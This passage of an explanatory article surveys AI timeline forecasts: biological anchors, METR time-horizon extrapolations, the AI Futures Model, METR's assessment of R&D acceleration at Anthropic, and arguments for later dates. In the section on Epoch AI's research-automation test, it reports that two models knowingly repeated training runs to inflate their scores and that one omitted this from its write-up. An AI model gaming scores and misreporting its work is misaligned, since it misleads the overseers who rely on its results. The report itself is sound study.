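| Neural network | What existing methods would need for a network about as demanding to run as a brain | 65% |
| Genome | What those methods would need for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems used during evolution | 10% |
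| None of these | Much more than the anchors imply | 10% |

The last row, as Epoch AI explains, allows for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The neural network anchor depends heavily on how long a system must act before it can learn whether it did well. A hypothetical network that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples would take 10³⁰ operations to train if each example lasted one second. If each lasted a year, as it might for a system learning to run a company, training would take about 3 × 10³⁷ operations. Cotra split this anchor into short, medium and long versions because nobody knew which was right.

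Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each future year by multiplying the likely budget by the number of operations a dollar would buy. She also allowed for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. For example, $1 billion at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar buys 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, those operations achieve as much as 10²⁸ would have with 2020 methods. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the chance that training it with 2020 methods would take 10²⁸ operations or fewer. In her projection, this chance reached 50% in about 2050.

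The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the result depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgment. If affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every three years, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by nine years. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. If the anchors are separate estimates of a single quantity, Bayesian statistics would merge them into one narrower estimate that lies between them. Cotra instead treated them as rival possibilities, which leaves a much wider range.

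Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He argued that brains and computers use compute so differently that a figure for one gives no useful information about the other, and that people had been deriving wrong dates from biology for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. But AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. The project considers this a surprisingly good record, though neither date has passed yet.

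In 2022 Cotra moved her median date ten years earlier, to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI trained on short tasks such as programming could speed up AI research. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits her with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving and that an AI boom would follow, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

Faster growth in the inputs can explain much of the change. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used the same biological comparison as Cotra's model to estimate the compute requirement, and it originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer figures for both gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about twenty years before 2050.

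### What METR's time horizons measure

By 2025 AI systems could do enough useful work that forecasters could extrapolate from their performance and no longer needed the brain as a guide. The most influential data came from METR, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI systems then attempt each task, usually six times.

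For each AI system METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂*H* − log₂*t*)))

*H* is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* = 50%. The number β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.7 it is about a quarter as long.

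A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI systems usually work several times faster, but they cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because the people who set the times did not know the project beforehand. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

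The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the rate depends on the period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

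### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

years to target = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time in years

In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3 hours. A common target is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That is 667 times longer, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times (log₂ 667). It would reach the target in 38 months, in mid-2029, if it doubled every four months, or in 66 months, in late 2031, if it doubled every seven.

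The November figures give an earlier date, but for a less demanding standard. The horizon would have to double 5.6 times to grow from 40 hours, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate, to 2,000 hours. That would take until mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or until early 2030 if each takes seven.

The biggest problem is that nobody knows what the target should be. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding or whether it would take 100 years. Starting from the April horizon, the choice has these effects:

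| Target (80% success) | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 100 years of work (200,000 hours) | August 2031 | August 2035 |

All these dates are well before 2050, because under exponential growth a target 1,200 times longer takes only about ten more doublings to reach. Anyone who uses METR's data to defend a date near 2050 has to argue that the growth will slow sharply or that the tasks measure the wrong thing.

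Errors in the horizon itself have a fairly small effect on the arrival date. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with an allowance for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift the date by only five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people for harder tasks. If it did, those people would have finished faster, and METR would have underestimated both the length of those tasks and the recent growth in AI's abilities.

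Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the horizon's past growth may have come from this easier range, which the best systems passed long ago.

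The tasks may also be too unlike ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's data and a general index of AI ability with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold error is five doublings, or a delay of 20 to 35 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports a gap in work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

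### Could growth be faster than exponential?

In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The time for *n* doublings is then 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. Starting from April 2026, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 25 months, in May 2028, and becomes infinite after 40 months, in August 2029. Raising the target above 2,000 hours, by any amount, therefore delays the arrival date by less than 15 months.

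An infinite horizon means that an AI is at least as reliable as people on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project argues that for AI to reach that point, the curve must eventually bend upward. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes one way this might happen in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). People can rarely divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they nearly always divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage a project of any size by giving pieces to copies of itself. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

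The measurements don't show whether the trend is bending upward. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The later speed-up could be the start of an upward bend, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned toward attributing it to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. That expansion would have to slow once reinforcement learning used most of the companies' compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for similar reasons that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which also suggests that the new training methods caused it.

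So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. In January 2026 Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but a model released in February already reached about 12 hours. She then raised her forecast to over 100 hours. The horizon METR reported in November, a working week, is between her two forecasts. A doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the long-run average but longer than the 89 days METR had measured for the period from 2024, so it doesn't show that each doubling is now quicker than the last.

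### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model to account for the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which a simple extrapolation ignores. The model has 33 adjustable numbers, some based on data and the rest on intuition. The forecasters run it many times with different values from the ranges they consider plausible, and the results form a probability curve for each milestone.

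The model first estimates when an Automated Coder will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version derived this date from METR's time horizons, then adjusted it for slower growth in compute and staff, help from AI itself, and superexponential growth.

Faster coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The project calls the ability to make this choice well "research taste." The model estimates how soon AI's research taste will match the best human researcher's, the point at which the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

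After that, better AI helps improve the next AI. The speed of this feedback loop depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI takes six months to double the speed of research, and each further doubling takes 30% less time than the last, the first five doublings take 17 months in all. If each takes 20% longer instead, they take 45 months. Counting only improvements in research taste, the project's median case in December 2025 was the slower one, but each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of its simulations. Growth in compute would make both cases faster.

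The AI Futures Project's model is detailed, but its dates still depend heavily on one uncertain guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only the number that controls superexponential growth could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight adjustable numbers and predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated in about 2032. This date agrees with the AI Futures Project's, which is some reassurance that the extra detail isn't producing the early dates, but both models use recent trends that might not last.

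### How the dates moved after *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with an earlier model of the same kind. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's median values, the model gave January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he distrusted the model.

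The new model of December 2025 moved the superexponential date almost five years later, to December 2031, and most of that delay came from correcting the forecasters' own mistakes rather than from disappointing AI progress. About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had wrongly assumed that each improvement in algorithms would be as easy as the last, and it also contained a programming error. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including the compute needed for experiments added about another. Other revised estimates, mainly about the horizon trend, added one more.

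By August 2026 they had moved their dates earlier twice. These are their personal medians for the Automated Coder, which include adjustments for things the model leaves out:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes most of the April change to new measurements. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate from three years to one for the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that second change on judgment, since no measurement shows which horizon is enough.

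By August the forecasters doubted that any particular horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when one would arrive. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They extrapolated the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

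The weak point is the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If nothing else changes, a starting value of 1.1 gives October 2029 and a value of 4 gives September 2027.

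The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three, and growth in horizons, uplift and revenue comes from the same few AI models.

The forecasters also compare events with their scenario. In April 2026 they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August they estimated 70–90%, depending on the measure. At 75%, developments that take three months in the scenario take four in reality, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was more accurate about technology than about society. Its largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, and it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

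Their medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050, though his median was January 2029. All these forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically possible. The project moved its dates earlier again in November.

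### Adoption and authority

None of these calculations includes the time it takes people to adopt AI or to give it authority. Cotra's calculation estimates the year when a developer could afford to train a transformative system. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out the customers, colleagues and regulators who affect most jobs. The definition of the Automated Coder depends on what an AI company would prefer to do with its own programmers, and an AI company has unusually strong reasons to adopt AI quickly.

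Revenue comes closest to measuring reliance on AI, because customers have to choose to pay, but even enormous revenue would not show who makes the decisions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. The project called this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom leveled off. Economists use growth models to examine more carefully what limits such an expansion.

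A person could therefore accept 2028 for the Automated Coder and still expect people to be in charge in 2100. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project expected a gap of more than three centuries between AI surpassing humans in ability and AI becoming dominant. But the gap could be close to zero if the feedback loop produced an AI that could take control without anyone's permission.

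## What is the case for AI surpassing human experts before 2030?

The case for AI surpassing human experts before 2030 is that AI will soon do most of the research that produces better AI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Forecasters now usually describe a narrower version, in which AI first surpasses people at AI research, and that research then produces AI that surpasses them at everything else. For about sixty years nobody could test the idea, because AI did too little AI research to measure its effect. In 2026 METR tried to measure that effect at Anthropic, and many forecasters moved their dates earlier as a result.

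### When the feedback loop speeds up

A company with automated researchers could go faster by buying more chips, but chip factories take years to build. An intelligence explosion within a year or two would therefore have to come mostly from better software, which lets the same chips do more research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe when this could happen using *r*, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Progress speeds up without more hardware only if *r* is greater than 1.

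Suppose that *r* is 1.5, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, for each doubling. The second doubling therefore takes 1.59 times as much work as the first, but the AI now works twice as fast, so it needs only 1.59 ÷ 2 = 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.75, the second doubling takes 2.52 times as much work and 1.26 times as long. The next few rounds look like this:

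| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15.1 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 19 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fifth | 30.2 | 12 | 4.8 |
| **All five** | **100** | **60** | **40** |

With *r* at 1.5, all later doublings combined would take another 18 months, although physical limits would stop the process first. With *r* at 0.75, the software would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Eth and Davidson also discuss two obstacles that this calculation omits. Researchers may need rapidly growing computing power to discover better algorithms, and each new AI system takes time to train.

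### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No company has automated all of its research, so nobody has observed AI improving itself without human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an earlier stage, in which AI helps human researchers. A small METR team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

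The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

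METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate very uncertain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" that this might change soon.

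Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed this evidence to avoid helping its competitors. METR's staff did see the evidence, but they write that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they disagreed among themselves.

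Anthropic's earlier public statements seem to have understated its progress, though a company about to sell shares to the public might be suspected of exaggerating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

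Some or all of the speed-up in the public data could be a single jump in scores, because Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models larger than its earlier ones, during this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A forum user who redrew METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. If so, it is better to extrapolate from 1.63 than from 1.9, because the company cannot count on a similar jump every year.

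### From a doubled pace to 2027

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step estimate to work out how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more compute for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four with the same growth in compute requires three units from software. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
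2. Software researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress three times as fast through labor alone therefore takes nine times the labor, and making it twice as fast takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs more and more labor just to maintain its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10.

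She compares this to researchers who experience ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models multiply their output by about 12, up from the average of 4 they reported in April. This is close to her figure, but such estimates tend to be too high.

Kwa (2026) used less subjective data. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. His result is compatible with Cotra's figure of 10, but also with a much smaller one.

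Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. Better AI would multiply research labor again, which would produce better AI sooner. An extrapolation she calls naive gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. It depends on every part of the loop continuing to work as well as it does now.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar date by several routes. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. (If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the additional 0.9, its share is about 0.7.) This put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up this large by November 2026 a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

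| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
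| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Davidson's model gives this date only if it assumes that software improvements alone can cause an explosion. The February date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

From these estimates, the forecasters conclude that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and that AI has a 35–65% chance of surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows the work. They warn that companies are not on track to give this AI the goals they intend before it begins designing its successors.

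The methods agree closely, but most of them use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's own staff. If those are too high, most of the dates are too early. The February date also relies on keeping only the model runs that match an observation to which the model gave a chance of less than 4%. This assumes that the observation is right, although either it or the model may be wrong. The forecasters examined several explanations for their model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

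Others moved their predicted dates earlier at about the same time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because so many of these people were responding to the same assessment, their agreement is little additional evidence for it.

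### Can AI do the research by itself?

A Superhuman AI Researcher must replace people, not just help them, and direct tests suggest that AI was still far from this in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training method in which an AI learns from its own mistakes, and tested two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and asked it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

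Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that did not count. Sol also seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company that relied on such agents would have to check all their results, which would take some of the time they saved.

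Newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method. Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it but stopped after several failed experiments. So AI has trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

These results are consistent with METR's, because an AI that cannot finish a research project alone can still make a human researcher much faster by writing code and running experiments. Epoch AI's test covered only one problem, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test is good evidence that AI could not replace researchers in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about the end of 2027.

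OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven in their skills. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI says that people are still central to its AI development. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a test in which five models had 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine learning problems. The models had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell below the target.

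Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate. Models designed tests for METR, but its staff found none of them useful, which suggests that the models' research taste was still poor. Patel is more optimistic because AI has advanced quickly in fields where computers can check the answers, and he expects the same to happen in AI research. Much of that research produces a measurable score, but a score is a less reliable check than a formal proof. An AI can raise its score without improving the method, as both of Epoch AI's original test subjects did.

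METR's figures have the same limitation, because they measure progress on tasks that a computer can grade. METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum scores on many benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the acceleration is real but limited to tasks with clear answers, AI could take over much of the coding and testing by 2028 while people still choose research directions.

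### Computing power for experiments

Even an excellent AI researcher has to run experiments to learn which ideas work. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the company also uses compute to test new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

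software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labor's 55% makes AI responsible for about 44% of the speed-up, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Extra research compute would also weaken Cotra's estimate. She found that tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labor if compute for experiments stays on its old trend. But if that compute also triples, the company needs only three times the labor. AI would then be helping researchers much less than she thinks, and future progress would depend more on how many chips the company could get.

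Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so it may not have happened. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models' abilities and making them safe, which might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. Even on Tadepalli's account, AI is one of the largest causes of the acceleration. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made that worthwhile, AI is indirectly responsible for more of the acceleration than his figure suggests.

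Davidson, who helped to develop the condition on *r*, became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **Better AI produces more research labor.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in labor.
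- **More labor produces more effective research.** Some economists expect a shortage of compute to cancel most of the benefit. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this view, but that compute could still become a limit later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs.
- **More effective research produces better AI.** This link seems only slightly stronger than before if AI's labor caused most of the acceleration.

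Davidson's argument about the second link assumes that compute growth did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic expanded its research compute as its AI improved, its doubled pace is weak evidence of what would happen if AI improved and compute did not grow. Davidson thinks the evidence could still turn out to point towards an explosion or against one.

AI could surpass human experts around 2030 even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating. Suppose AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, and surpassing top experts in every field would have taken another six years at the old pace. It would then take two to three years, so AI would surpass them between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. If it would have taken fifteen years at the old pace,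 AI would surpass them between late 2032 and mid-2035. AI would therefore surpass experts before 2030 only if AI research is automated very soon, and either progress keeps accelerating or AI that can match the best AI researchers is already fairly close to surpassing the best experts in every other field.

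## What could push the dates back by decades?

AI would have to keep improving at roughly its 2026 pace to surpass human experts around 2030. It could fall behind that pace if it turns out to lack an ability that nobody knows how to build, if chips, power, money or data run short, or if people decide to slow the work down.

### Erdil's case for later dates

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for AI to automate all the work people can do remotely. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at 30%.

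Erdil based his forecast mainly on revenue, because no benchmark measures whether AI can do a whole job. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to about $20 trillion for the world and asked when AI revenue would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent average rate.

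However, industries rarely grow that fast for long. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil expected the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year:

| Growth rate after each doubling | Time for the seventh doubling | Time for all seven |
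|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 year | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| Falls by half (a constant amount added each year) | 64 years | 127 years |

So far, revenue growth has not slowed in this way. The leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Erdil also pointed out that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, roughly the world's economic output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out. It has probably risen now, because revenue grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

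Erdil doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development before it had automated much of the economy, because researchers also need computing power and real-world data. He gave a 10% chance that within a decade software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much more computing power. He called his arguments "not very strong." METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled weakens them further, but that is far short of the tenfold increase he considered unlikely.

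Erdil does not seem to have published a new date since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts from 15 people and groups, including him. It reports that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Most who revised during 2025 had chosen a later one, so forecasts could move later again.

### Memory, learning and judgment

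An AI model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so six months of work do not change it as they would change a new employee. It can reread its notes, but these may be a poor substitute for memory. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists this among the reasons AI might take longer than he expects. He still gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045.

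The best reply is that notes have worked better than many people expected. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Developers can also retrain a model on records of its own work. But a week is much shorter than the years a manager spends getting to know a company. If longer jobs need a new way of learning, nobody can use existing trends to predict when someone will find it.

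AI also has trouble with vague goals. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, says the scenario depends on AI learning to choose an approach to a large project and to notice when it has chosen the wrong one. Lifland argued that AI would learn this judgment from big programming projects and then apply it to other work.

The evidence from 2026 supports only part of his argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete enormous software projects when the results are easy to check. Its author therefore raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. It describes experiments in which AI managers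 run a real café and a shop, and have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Nobody yet knows how much of the skill AI gains on well-defined tasks carries over to this kind of work.

Even a few missing abilities can slow the whole process. If AI did 80% of a research job instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the job would go only five times as fast. Going faster would require AI to take over some of the remaining work, which is probably the hardest part.

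### Physical skill

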